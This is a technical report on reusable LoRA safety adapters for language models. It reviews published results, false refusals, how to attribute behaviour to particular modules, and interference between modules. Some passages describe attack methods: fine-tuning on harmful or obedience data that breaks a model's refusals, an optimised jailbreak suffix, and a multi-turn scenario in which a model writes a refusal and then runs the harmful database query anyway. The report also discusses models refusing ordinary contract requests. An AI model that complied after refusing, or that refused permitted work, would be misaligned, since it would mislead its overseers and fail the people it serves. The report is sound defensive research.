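The comparison is not entirely fair to the other methods, because Wang and colleagues ran them with default settings. Djuhera and colleagues found that the best threshold for SafeMERGE differed between models, from 0.65 for Qwen-2 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1, and they tuned Safe LoRA's threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. Hsu and colleagues had to change about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat but up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *SaLoRA* also criticises Safe LoRA for depending on its settings.

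The choice of models for V makes this worse. Wang and colleagues calculated V for both Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE using a model they had deliberately made unsafe instead of the usual pretrained model. Djuhera and colleagues found that changing the models used for V mostly changed which threshold was appropriate, so a default threshold may not suit this V. SafeGene, by contrast, used a layer ratio that Wang and colleagues had tested on Qwen2.5-7B itself. The average also leaves out AdvBench, where SafeGene did worst on that model.

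### Results from other teams

Each of these methods looks best in the paper that introduced it. In the SafeMERGE paper, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics and used Llama Guard 3 to detect harmful answers. On the DirectHarm test set, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 14.2% to 22.1%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 19.4% and SafeMERGE to 10.1%, and both gave slightly better mathematics scores. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the task data gave 12.5%, close to SafeMERGE's result.

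*SaLoRA* reports similar success for its own method. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca at rank 16 raised the share of test prompts it answered harmfully from 1.4% to 11.7%. With Safe LoRA the share was 8.5%, and with SaLoRA it was 2.9%. SaLoRA had an advantage because its safety prompts came from AdvBench, as did the test prompts, though from a different part of it.

Hsu and colleagues reported that Safe LoRA brought safety close to the original model's, even after fine-tuning on purely harmful data. Three outside teams have since tested it, and each time it recovered only part of the lost safety: about a third in *SaLoRA*'s test on Llama-3.1-8B, about three-quarters when Djuhera and colleagues tuned it for the same model after mathematics training, and just over half in Wang and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a version that shrinks the parts of an update outside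 the safe directions instead of removing them.

All the SafeGene results above come from the team that designed it, so the company should expect a smaller benefit on its own models. The idea of a reusable safety module has somewhat broader support. Djuhera and colleagues reused one safety LoRA across several tasks, and Wang and colleagues found a clear benefit when they tested SafeMERGE with their own safety LoRA.

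### Stronger safety and false refusals

Wang and colleagues recommend checking for excessive refusals before using the module, but they do not report a false refusal rate. Their accuracy tests would not reveal excessive refusals, because a film review rarely resembles a harmful request. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) measured the rate in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* and found that the safest setting refused too much.

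They trained two LoRAs for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task module learned from 30 instructions that told the model to be absolutely obedient, a format that Qi and colleagues had already shown could break a model's refusals. The safety module learned from 10 to 30 harmful prompts with suitable refusals. Gudipudi and colleagues combined the modules by stacking their matrices, which gives the product sum:

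ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW_task + λΔW_safe

They then measured the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst score.

| λ | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task module only) | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 32.9% |
| 0.4 | 2.0% |

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came between 0.3 and 0.4. A developer who tested only the first three settings would have had no reason to expect this, so the company should test several strengths rather than estimate from two.

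At 0.4 the model also began refusing harmless prompts from XSTest. Gudipudi and colleagues consider 0.3 the more balanced setting, although a third of the answers to harmful prompts still received the highest harmfulness rating. They tested false refusals on only 50 prompts and had also used XSTest as a source of training prompts for both modules, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The safety module also rejected normal prompts when they left softer, more conversational refusals out of the training data.

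The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safety module. Raising λ to 0.4 also cuts the task module to 60% of its strength, and in this experiment the task module was the source of the harm. Gudipudi and colleagues do not report a run with the task module at 60% strength and no safety module, which would separate the two effects.

GPT-4's scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. The task module taught the model to open its answers by promising complete obedience. Gudipudi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 rated such answers as harmful even when the next sentence was a refusal. If the promise became less common as λ increased, the score would have improved even if the model complied with just as many harmful requests.

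They also kept the task module at full strength while raising the safety module's coefficient from 0.1 to 1, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.39 to 0.32. SafeGene added its module at full strength with almost no loss, but Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy on the task each model had just learned. They had also trained their module on harmless examples. The company may be able to run both modules at full strength, as it would like, but it should check general ability as well as the contract summaries.

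### Generating a module for a chosen policy

A single safety module enforces one definition of what is harmful. The company might want its customer-service model to avoid all discussion of drugs but its model for pharmacists to answer questions about them. If each of n policies can be on or off, a separate module for each combination would mean 2ⁿ modules, or 256 for eight policies.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains one network to produce the module for any combination of policies. A frozen model turns the text of each policy into a vector. A small trainable network combines the vectors for the policies that are switched on, and another network generates the LoRA's A and B matrices from the result. Every layer of the language model receives the same LoRA, which keeps the generator's output small.

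To train the generator, they collected answers that a reasoning model had written with and without particular policies in its prompt. The generator first learned to reproduce the answers that matched the active policies, then to prefer them over answers that did not. They tested it on two reasoning models from DeepSeek with every policy active. The safety rate below is the share of answers to harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe.

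| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No added policies | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies written in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Separate fine-tuning | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Generated module | 0.901 | 0.976 |

The generated module did slightly better than separate fine-tuning. For the larger model, it used an average of 577 tokens per query, compared with 2,082 when the policies were in the prompt.

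Generated modules can add restrictions more reliably than they can remove them. When Pathmanathan and Huang turned off the misinformation and privacy policies together, the 7B model mentioned them 77% and 52% less often in its reasoning, respectively. But turning off the privacy and sexual-content policies also changed how often it mentioned misinformation, which should have stayed the same. The model also kept refusing some kinds of request after the relevant policy was turned off, because its original training had taught it to refuse them.

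In their main experiments, Pathmanathan and Huang attached the modules to the same two models they had used to train the generator. They did not fine-tune those models for other tasks first, so their results do not show whether a generated module would still work on the company's contract model.

### Conversations and tools

Wang and colleagues tested each model with one written prompt and one answer at a time. They list multi-turn attacks, other languages and tool use as areas that need further study. Djuhera and colleagues likewise used direct harmful requests and deliberately left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *SaLoRA* includes one jailbreak test, in which the attacker adds an optimised string of 128 tokens to every harmful prompt. SaLoRA's version of Llama-3.1-8B remained about as safe as the original, but the attack used only a single message.

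The company's database model needs a different test. A user could ask for a customer list, then home addresses, then the customers who live alone, all in separate messages, and no single query would look especially harmful. The model might also write a refusal and then issue the query anyway. A judge that reads only the final answer would count this as a success for the safety module, so the company would have to inspect the queries as well as the text.

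## Finding out which module causes a behaviour

A month after the company attaches its safety module to the contract model, customers complain that the model refuses to summarise ordinary clauses. The company wants to know which module is responsible. People use the word "attribution" for three different things it could produce in reply:

- a record of which modules the company loaded, and at what coefficients
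- a measurement of what changes when the company removes a module
- an account of how a module acts inside the model, such as which layers push towards refusal and on which inputs

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines modularity as a correspondence between a system's components and the functions they perform. Freezing a module keeps the record of that component accurate, but other modules can still change its function by changing its inputs.

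### Removing a module

The company removes a module by setting its coefficient to zero, then runs the same prompts again. Setting the module's B matrices to zero has the same effect, and the company can do this a few layers at a time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses this procedure on a LoRA for Qwen3-8B, restoring the original matrices after each measurement so that one test does not affect the next.

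Everything else has to stay the same, including the judge, the generation settings and the other modules' coefficients. If the company refits those coefficients after removing the safety module, it measures two changes at once. The result also describes only this combined model, and doesn't show what the contract module would have learned under different training conditions.

Testing the removal of only one module can easily mislead. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the base model refuses 1% of ordinary contract requests. It refuses 2% with the safety module alone, 1% with the contract module alone, and 15% with both. Starting from both, removing the safety module cuts refusals by 14 percentage points, and removing the contract module cuts them by 13. Most of the refusals occur only when both modules are present, perhaps because the contract module changes the inputs on which the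 safety module acts. The two removal effects can't be each module's share of the increase, because they add up to 27 points and refusals rose by only 14.

Removing one module at a time can also miss a cause. If either module alone raised refusals to 15% and both together raised them to 16%, removing one would lower refusals by only one percentage point, and the company might wrongly conclude that neither module raises them.

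### Measuring the interaction between two modules

The remedy is to measure all four combinations. Call the safety module S and the task module T, and let f be the behaviour the company is measuring, such as the attack success rate (ASR). The interaction is

f(ST) − f(S) − f(T) + f(0)

where f(0) is the result for the base model, f(S) and f(T) are the results with one module attached, and f(ST) is the result with both. If the two effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. Each module needs the same coefficient alone as it has in the combined model.

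Here are two invented cases that differ only in the last measurement.

| Modules attached | ASR, first case | ASR, second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 32% |
| S | 20% | 20% |
| T | 40% | 40% |
| S and T | 28% | 45% |
| Interaction | 0 points | 17 points |

In the first case, S lowers the ASR by 12 points whether or not T is present. In the second, S still lowers the ASR by 12 points on the base model, but adding S to the task model raises it from 40% to 45%. A company that tested the safety module only on the base model would miss this increase and make its product less safe by attaching the module.

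Small interactions are hard to detect because the formula combines the errors of four measurements. With 300 independent prompts per measurement, the interaction in the second case would have a standard error of about 5.4 points. That would be small enough to detect an interaction of 17 points, but not one of 8. Running the same 300 prompts through all four models usually helps, because a prompt that succeeds against all of them cancels out. The company can then calculate the interaction for each prompt and average the results. It should also look at the values for individual prompts, since positive interactions on some and negative ones on others can average to zero.

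The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose S halves the base model's ASR from 2% to 1% and the task model's from 40% to 20%. The interaction is −19 percentage points, but in relative terms there is none, because S halves the ASR in both models. This matters for safety modules because a well-behaved base model leaves them almost no room to improve it. The company should decide in advance whether it cares about points or ratios, and publish all four ASRs either way.

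### Interactions among public modules

Aharon and colleagues report all four measurements needed for this test in their mathematics scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, although they did not set out to run it. The base model scored 0.498 on GSM8K, the mathematics module alone 0.527, the function-calling module alone 0.365, and both together 0.447. If the separate effects simply added, the pair would have scored 0.394, so the interaction is +5.3 points. The mathematics module added 2.9 points to the base model but 8.2 to the model damaged by the function-calling module. If the four measurements were independent, this interaction would be just under two standard errors from zero, so it is suggestive at best.

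A similar calculation for their two rejected Llama modules, starting from the four accepted ones, gives an interaction of −1.1 points, well within the noise. One of the two had almost no effect on the weights, so it could hardly interact with anything.

Aharon and colleagues also added the four accepted Llama modules one after another, measuring GSM8K accuracy at each step. The table compares each module's effect alone with its effect when added to the modules above it.

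| Module | Alone, in points | Added in sequence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Mathematics | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| General language | −5.3 | −2.2 |
| Medicine | +1.6 | −2.6 |
| Total | −10.6 | −10.4 |

(The last step uses the original score of 0.603 for all four modules. With the later rerun, the medicine module's effect is −1.4.)

The totals match almost exactly, but the individual effects do not, so the matching totals are weaker evidence that the effects add up than they seem. The medicine module helped slightly on its own but hurt when it came last, and the general-language module did less than half as much damage in sequence as it did alone. Any one of these differences could be noise, but a developer who compared only the totals would have missed them. Adding the modules in a different order might also have changed how much damage was attributed to each.

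### Shapley values and how they divide an interaction

One way to avoid depending on a particular order is to average over all of them. This gives the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, uses it to divide credit among the members. For module i in a set of n modules, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C with i) − f(C) ]

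The sum runs over every group C of the other modules, including the empty group, and |C| is the number of modules in C. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the modules in C come before module i. The second bracket is what module i adds when it joins the modules in C.

With two modules, there are only two orders. The table works out the values for the two invented cases.

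| Change in ASR, in points | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| S added to the base model | −12 | −12 |
| S added after T | −12 | +5 |
| Shapley value of S | −12 | −3.5 |
| T added to the base model | +8 | +8 |
| T added after S | +8 | +25 |
| Shapley value of T | +8 | +16.5 |

The values always add up to the total change, which is −4 points in the first case and +13 in the second. This makes them convenient for a report, and *Compositional RL* notes that no other rule satisfies the same four fairness conditions. However, the values add up because they split the interaction between the modules. In the second case, each module receives half of the 17 points, which turns S's effect of −12 into −3.5. A reader would conclude that the safety module helps a little, although removing it from the combined model would lower the ASR by 5 points.

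The company should therefore report the interaction alongside the Shapley values. *Lluna* (2026) does this for a system that combines different types of input. In one of its tests, clinical records and PET scans both have positive Shapley values, but their interaction is negative, so together they improve predictions by less than the sum of their separate contributions.

### How many combinations there are

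Each module can be present or absent, so n modules make 2ⁿ combinations. Five modules need 32 test runs, which is feasible, but thirty need about 1.07 billion. Sampling random orders of adding modules gives an estimate without testing every combination, but even this can take a lot of computation. *ShapLoRA* (2026) scores the separate ranks within LoRAs by a related method and describes its measure as needing too much computation to calculate in full, although it needs less than a true Shapley value.

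A company with thirty modules could measure the base model, each module alone and every pair, which takes 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 runs. These runs would find interactions between two modules but not those that need three. They would also measure each pair without the other 28 modules, whose presence may change how the pair behaves.

It would take much less computation to predict from the modules themselves which pairs will interfere. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tested this on 200 pairs of LoRAs, each trained on a single document, by merging every pair with TIES and measuring the change in accuracy. Neither the difference in meaning between the two documents nor the distance between the two sets of weights predicted the change, with correlations within 0.016 of zero. Interference between modules for broader skills might be easier to predict, but for now there is no good substitute for running the combinations.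 This is a reason to use few modules. The company's contract model has two, so it needs only four runs.

### When effects add up

Small updates are more likely to have effects that add up. Let f now be something that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability that the model starts its answer with a refusal. For modules with updates ΔS and ΔT and coefficients c_S and c_T, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

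f(ST) ≈ f(0) + c_S g·ΔS + c_T g·ΔT + ½c_S² ΔSᵀHΔS + ½c_T² ΔTᵀHΔT + c_S c_T ΔSᵀHΔT

Here g is the gradient of f, which measures how f responds to a small change in each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. Only the last term, the interaction, involves more than one module. For very small updates, it is negligible compared with the first-order terms.

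If the company halves both coefficients, the first-order effects halve but this interaction falls to a quarter. So reducing the coefficients is a reasonable first response when two modules interfere, although it also weakens their intended effects. The approximation fails when the updates are large enough, because it leaves out the higher-order terms.

H also links weights in different matrices and layers. Adding modules as a product sum avoids cross terms within a matrix, but does not affect these links.

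Modules' effects on the ASR may not add up even if their effects on log-probabilities do. Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever its refusal score is above zero. The base model's score is 1, and each of two modules lowers it by 0.6. Either module alone leaves the score at 0.4, so the model still refuses, but both together lower it to −0.2, so it complies. The modules' effects on the score are additive, and the apparent interaction in the ASR comes from the threshold. The company can distinguish this from an interaction in the scores by recording refusal probabilities as well as the judge's verdicts.

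### Weight disentanglement

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested whether first-order effects explain why developers can add updates together. They fully fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks and added up the eight updates. On the smallest version, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. When they applied the same updates to a first-order approximation of the model, it reached only 57.1%, so the higher-order terms evidently accounted for much of the gain.

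This doesn't mean that the tasks interacted, because a module's own second-order term is not an interaction. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the condition for adding updates successfully is one they call weight disentanglement:

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

In this formula, θ₀ is the base model's weights, τₜ is the update for task t and αₜ is its coefficient. The function gₜ must be zero for every input outside task t, and g₀ must be zero for every input inside any of the tasks. So on a photograph of a car, the combined model behaves exactly as if only the car module were attached, and on an input that belongs to no task, it behaves like the base model. These functions can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

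To measure how far a real model falls short of this with two tasks, they calculate

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[ dist( f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

For each task, this measure runs the model on that task's inputs and compares its output with only that task's module to its output with both modules. The distance between the two outputs is 1 if the predicted labels differ and 0 if they match, so the error is the share of predictions that change, summed over the two tasks. A model can have an error of zero and still be bad at both tasks, because the error counts only the predictions that change when the other task's module is added.

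For CLIP, the error was small near the base model's weights and grew when the coefficients rose above 1. Pre-training was essential. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started the same small network from random weights, fine-tuning on single tasks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding the updates gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) later found disentanglement near the starting weights for every kind of pre-training it examined, and the effect was strongest with CLIP pre-training.

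Developers can also train for it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the first-order approximation itself, which raised combined accuracy from 71.4% to 76.5% for the smallest model and from 85.1% to 88.5% for the largest. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reduced the error further by adding a penalty during training, and the remaining errors were mostly at coefficients above 1. Both techniques are applied during training, so neither helps a company whose modules are already frozen.

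The definition of disentanglement may not suit safety modules, because it assumes that tasks have separate inputs, as photographs of cars and handwritten digits do. A harmful request about a contract falls within the tasks of both the safety module and the contract module. If the contract module had no effect on harmful prompts, as disentanglement requires, it could not have weakened the model's refusals, and the company would not need a safety module to repair them.

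Disentanglement is also stricter than zero interaction. In the first invented case, the interaction is zero, but T still raises the ASR by 8 points on prompts that should belong to S. Zero interaction is the more realistic goal here, but the company can still use the disentanglement error measure. It would count how often T changes the judge's verdict on harmful prompts when S is attached, and how often S changes the answers to contract questions when T is attached.

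### Why a coefficient is not an attribution

The public Llama modules had very unequal effects at equal coefficients, so a module's fitted coefficient is not a reliable substitute for measuring its influence. The sizes of the modules' updates did not predict their effects either.

Modules can also cancel each other out. Two modules with coefficients of 1 may do nothing together if they push the same weights in opposite directions, but removing either would expose the full effect of the other. Fitting can also give useful coefficients to modules that have learned nothing, as Liu and colleagues found when random modules performed almost as well as real ones. The coefficients belong in the record of how the company built the model, but the company has to remove a module to find out what it does.

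### Gradient-based attribution

Researchers can find out which parts of a module matter by removing each one separately and checking how the model's behaviour changes, without examining its internal computations. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) did this for a LoRA trained on reasoning and found that the parts in the feed-forward halves of the layers mattered more than those in the attention halves. Each part needs its own run, which becomes slow when a LoRA changes hundreds of matrices, but gradients can estimate all the effects together.

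Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used gradients to compare two behaviours of the same module. They trained LoRAs for Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, for example about the price and noise of washing machines. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature, and counted it as faithful if its reports matched its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the choices closely followed the hidden preferences but the reports were poor. After 3,000, both were good, although the training had never included reports.

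The team froze these two versions and trained a small extra LoRA on top of each for a character that neither version had encountered. Repeating this with other characters gave 32 pairs. They scored each small LoRA as follows:

1. They multiplied everything the small LoRA added to the model by a number β, and ran the model at seven values of β spaced evenly between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on).
2. At each value, they measured how far the model's word probabilities were from those with the LoRA fully on, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They counted only the words that mattered, such as the choice between A and B or the digits in a report.
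3. They calculated the gradient of this divergence with respect to every number that the LoRA added to a layer's output, and multiplied each gradient by the number that the LoRA would add there at full strength.
4. They averaged the products over the seven values of β, added them up over the words in the prompt, and averaged over 50 prompts.

In symbols, the scores for one matrix are

a = Σₜ (1/K) Σₖ δₜ(βₖ) ⊙ ∇L(βₖ)

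where K is 7, δₜ is the LoRA's unscaled output at word t, L is the divergence and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Averaging over several strengths matters because a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. The scores for all the matrices add up to roughly the total change in divergence between β = 0 and β = 1. With three or fewer values of β, the results were much weaker than with seven, and they settled down from four onwards.

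Atkinson and colleagues calculated one set of scores for the choices and one for the reports, then measured the cosine similarity between them. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, both sets of scores peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the scores for the reports also peaked at layer 38, but the scores for the choices peaked at layer 49.

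The scores are estimates rather than interventions, so the team checked them with a removal test. They ranked a LoRA's matrices by their scores on one behaviour, switched off all but the highest-ranked ones and measured how much of the other behaviour remained. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given amount, which is good evidence that these models' choices and reports rely on more of the same weights.

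This result is weaker evidence that the scores can identify a faithful model. The two groups overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that the method distinguishes groups, not individuals. All the faithful models also share one frozen version and all the unfaithful ones share the other, so the similarity might reflect something else that changed during the 2,000 extra training steps. When the team compared 100 characters within a single version, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

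The company could adapt this to its contract model by turning up the safety and contract modules together and adding up each module's scores. It would have to replace the divergence with the probability of a refusal, because a module can change the model's predictions a lot without making it refuse. The main advantage with thirty modules is that the amount of computation would hardly grow with their number.

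But these scores also split the credit for interactions between modules. If a behaviour depends on the product of two modules' strengths, each module gets half the credit when both are turned up together. For the needless refusals that required both modules, each module would appear to be a moderate cause, and the scores would not show that removing either one would stop nearly all of the refusals. The scores would still be useful for choosing which removal tests to run first.

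A full account of the third kind would also explain what the high-scoring parts do. For example, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that, in the tasks it examined, a LoRA on one layer almost always added a vector along the same line, whatever the text. If the safety module worked like this, the company could check whether it adds the same vector for ordinary contract clauses as for harmful prompts.

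### Evidence on refusals

No published study seems to measure how much each of several frozen adapters contributes to a model's refusals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) attributes refusals to a model's attention and feed-forward parts, but these were trained together as a single network. SafeGene's results compare task models with and without the safety module, but Wang and colleagues do not report results for the safety module on the undamaged base model, so one of the four measurements is missing.

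In the closest study, *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. They trained one to refuse jailbreak prompts and the other to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. They then merged the two by several methods, giving each model a weight of 0.5.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harm ratings correct | Harmless prompts answered |
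|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Refusal model | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Rating model | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of the two | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |

The merged model behaved much more like the refusal model, even though the coefficients were equal. The refusal update was four to five times larger than the rating update in every layer, and the two were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011). Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the difference in size caused the imbalance. They tested this by retraining the refusal model on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, which made its update smaller. The average of the two models then refused only 58.8% of jailbreak prompts, but its ratings did not recover and were correct 10.5% of the time. Size probably explains part of the result. The researchers acknowledge that rescaling the original updates to the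 same norm would have been a cleaner test.

The ratings may also exaggerate how much the merged model lost. Guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, yet the base model scored 0.3%, presumably because it did not answer in the expected format. A merged model that refuses to answer gets no credit, even if it can still tell how harmful the prompt is. The rating model's low refusal rate may also be due to its answer format, since a model that replies to a jailbreak prompt with a number has neither refused nor helped.

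These figures don't provide the four measurements that the interaction formula needs, because Choudhary and colleagues tested the separate models at full strength and the merged model with both updates at half strength. Putting the refusal rates into the formula anyway gives an interaction of 21 points, which mixes any real interaction with the effect of halving the updates. Separating the two would take only two more runs, each with one update at half strength and the other left out.

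## Why safety spread across layers can defeat reuse

The four measurements show whether a safety module and a task module interact, but not why they do or whether different coefficients would help. The order of the layers explains much of the interaction, because the task module's updates in earlier layers change the signals that reach the safety module's updates in later ones.

### How two layers mix two modules

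Suppose a model has only two layers and no nonlinear functions. The first layer multiplies its input by W₁, and the second multiplies the result by W₂. Call the safety module's updates to these matrices S₁ and S₂, and the task module's updates T₁ and T₂. With both modules attached, the model multiplies its input by

(W₂ + S₂ + T₂)(W₁ + S₁ + T₁)

Multiplying this out gives nine products.

| Products | When they appear |
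|---|---|
| W₂W₁ | Always |
| S₂W₁, W₂S₁, S₂S₁ | With the safety module |
| T₂W₁, W₂T₁, T₂T₁ | With the task module |
| S₂T₁, T₂S₁ | Only with both |

In S₂T₁, the safety update in the second layer acts on whatever the task module added in the first. In T₂S₁, the roles are reversed. Even a product sum leads to these mixed products, because they arise when one layer feeds the next.

A scalar example shows how large they can be. Both base weights are 1, both safety updates are 0.5, both task updates are −0.4, and the output represents the push towards refusal on a harmful prompt.

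| Modules attached | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1.5 × 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Task | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Both | 1.1 × 1.1 | 1.21 |

If the two effects were additive, the output with both modules would be 2.25 + 0.36 − 1 = 1.61. The actual output is 0.40 lower because of the two mixed products, each of which is 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2. As a result, the safety module adds 1.25 to the base model's output but only 0.85 to the task model's.

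Here the company could easily make up the difference by raising the safety coefficient in both layers from 1 to about 1.34, which brings the output to 1.61. But this works because there is only one output to correct. A real layer handles thousands of numbers at once, and a coefficient scales the update's effect on all of them together.

With a safety coefficient of c₂ in the second layer, the safety update there contributes c₂S₂W₁, c₂S₂T₁ and a product of the two safety updates. The term c₂S₂W₁ is the safety module's effect on the base model, and c₂S₂T₁ is the unwanted mixture. Since c₂ multiplies both, the company can't remove the mixture without also removing the module's original effect. Coefficients on the task module have the same problem, because the one that would remove S₂T₁ also removes W₂T₁, which is part of the task module's own effect. Unless the matrices happen to cancel, coefficients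 can remove both mixed products and keep both modules only by confining the modules to the same single layer. Putting safety in one layer and the task in the other still leaves one mixed product.

A coefficient can still help if the mixing is mild. Suppose the safety module acts only in the second layer, where it pushes towards refusal in proportion to a harm signal. The signal is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for an ordinary contract clause, but the contract module's first-layer update raises the clause's signal to 0.8. If the model refuses when the push exceeds 0.5, a safety coefficient of 1 makes it refuse both, which would explain the customers' complaints. A coefficient of 0.6 reduces the pushes to 0.6 and 0.48, so the model refuses only the harmful prompt. As in the earlier rank-1 example, no coefficient can separate the two once their signals are equal.

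In a model with 32 such layers, there are 32 × 31 = 992 products that combine one safety update with one task update in a different layer, and many more that combine several of each. The company has only 32 coefficients, one per layer, to control all these products. Nonlinear functions make the mixing harder to write down but don't prevent it.

For LoRAs, the algebra also shows what would make a mixed product disappear. Writing each update as BA gives

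S₂T₁ = B_S (A_S B_T) A_T

where B_S and A_S belong to the safety module's second-layer update, and B_T and A_T to the task module's first-layer update. The small matrix A_S B_T measures how much of what the task module writes the safety module later reads. If it is zero, this product is zero whatever the coefficients.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

The mixed products would matter less if safety depended on directions in the weights that other training doesn't change. Two papers from 2025 seem to conflict on whether it depends on such directions.

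In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version, then used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which alignment changed each matrix most. Safe LoRA uses similar directions to decide which parts of a task update are safe.

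The researchers then fully fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. From each update they kept only the part in alignment's strongest directions, added it back to the aligned model and tested the result. If those directions were specific to safety, this part should preserve much of the harm but little of the mathematics. As a control, they kept the same number of directions chosen at random from the same decomposition.

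The table gives the results for a quarter of the directions. Accuracy was measured on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini scored answers to AdvBench prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter | Strongest quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
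| Llama-2 7B, accuracy | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

On the Qwen model, the strongest directions preserved about twice as much of both the harm and the gain in mathematics as random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which changing the weights has the most effect, whether good or bad. The results for Llama-2 7B fit this less well. The strongest directions preserved more than three times as much of the harm as random ones (0.60 points against 0.17) but barely more of the gain in mathematics (0.04 against 0.03). On Llama-3.2 1B the imbalance went the other way. Across the models, there is no consistent sign that the directions are specific to safety, but the two effects are less symmetrical than the conclusion suggests.

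They also tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned on a mixture that was 20% harmful, then removed the part of the update that lay in alignment's strongest directions. This reduced harmfulness about as quickly as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematics accuracy faster. They also tested ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B separately and found none where safety could be separated from other learning.

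Another test compared the updates with each other. If the columns of Q and R are the main directions of two updates, their overlap is

‖QᵀR‖²_F / min(k_Q, k_R)

where k_Q and k_R are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 when one set contains the other. Harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment, so one might expect those two updates to overlap most. In every model and layer, some other pair overlapped more, and in the main comparison it was the harmful update and the mathematics update. These two started from the same model and used the same training settings, which might explain some of their similarity. It would not explain a further result, in which the researchers did their own safety training and found that the mathematics update overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful one did.

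*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about LoRAs. It trains three instruction-tuned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, using either full fine-tuning or a LoRA, without adding general data. The ASR below is measured on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| Model | Training | ASR | MMLU | MATH-500 |
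|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.00% | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.36 | 12.6 |

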